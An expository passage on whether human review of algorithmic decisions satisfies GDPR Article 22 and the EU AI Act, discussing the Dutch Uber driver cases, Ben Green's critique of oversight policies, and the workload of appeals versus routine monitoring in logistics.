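Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Losing the account through which a driver earns a living is clearly a significant effect. The sequence of stops on a normal route probably isn't significant enough, and an order for 120 bottles isn't a decision about a person.

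Because of the word "solely", a case can depend on what the human reviewer did. Several drivers sued Uber in the Netherlands after it closed their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its software only flagged suspicious activity, and two members of a specialist team had to agree before the company closed an account. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this was human decision-making.

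The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, concluding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, or that anyone had properly heard the drivers' side before the decision. Having two reviewers did not make up for this.

A platform that wants to rely on human review therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did. A log with two names and two time stamps shows only that two people clicked. A better record would show which trips they examined, what the driver said and how often reviewers rejected the software's flags.

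Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a person really makes the decision, but the AI Act and the Directive still can.

### Whether a duty to oversee works

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable, since an agency can point to the person in charge instead of fixing the software. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Article 14 on similar grounds, arguing that there is no evidence that oversight works.

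People have improved some forecasts and orders in logistics, so "no evidence" is too strong a claim for this field. But planners also accept bad recommendations, and the Act's safeguard against this automation bias is weak. Article 14 requires a system to enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency, but a planner who is aware of it can still approve schedules without reading them.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it justify using one at all, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. His work concerns governments, and a parcel company has no voters to review its plans. Before relying on its overseers, though, the company could still test whether they notice wrong shifts and show the results to workers' representatives.

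One reply to Green is that these duties are also meant to let people contest decisions and to make someone responsible for them. A driver accused of fraud needs someone who can listen to an explanation and reverse the decision, however accurate the software is on average. Giving a particular person that authority also makes it harder for a company to blame the algorithm. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that companies take cues from the GDPR when they plan their oversight.

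This reply is convincing for appeals, partly because the worker brings private information to the reviewer. Appeals also focus review on decisions that someone has reason to think are wrong. If a company makes 10,000 shift decisions a week and workers contest 50, reviewing those for 20 minutes each takes about 17 hours. Reviewing all 10,000 decisions at the same pace would take over 3,300 hours.

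The reply is less convincing for routine monitoring, because a supervisor who is responsible for 10,000 decisions but has time to examine 50 may only take the blame for the software's mistakes. But appeals can't fully replace monitoring. Workers who fear losing shifts may not complain, and a worker who never hears about a better shift doesn't know there is anything to contest.
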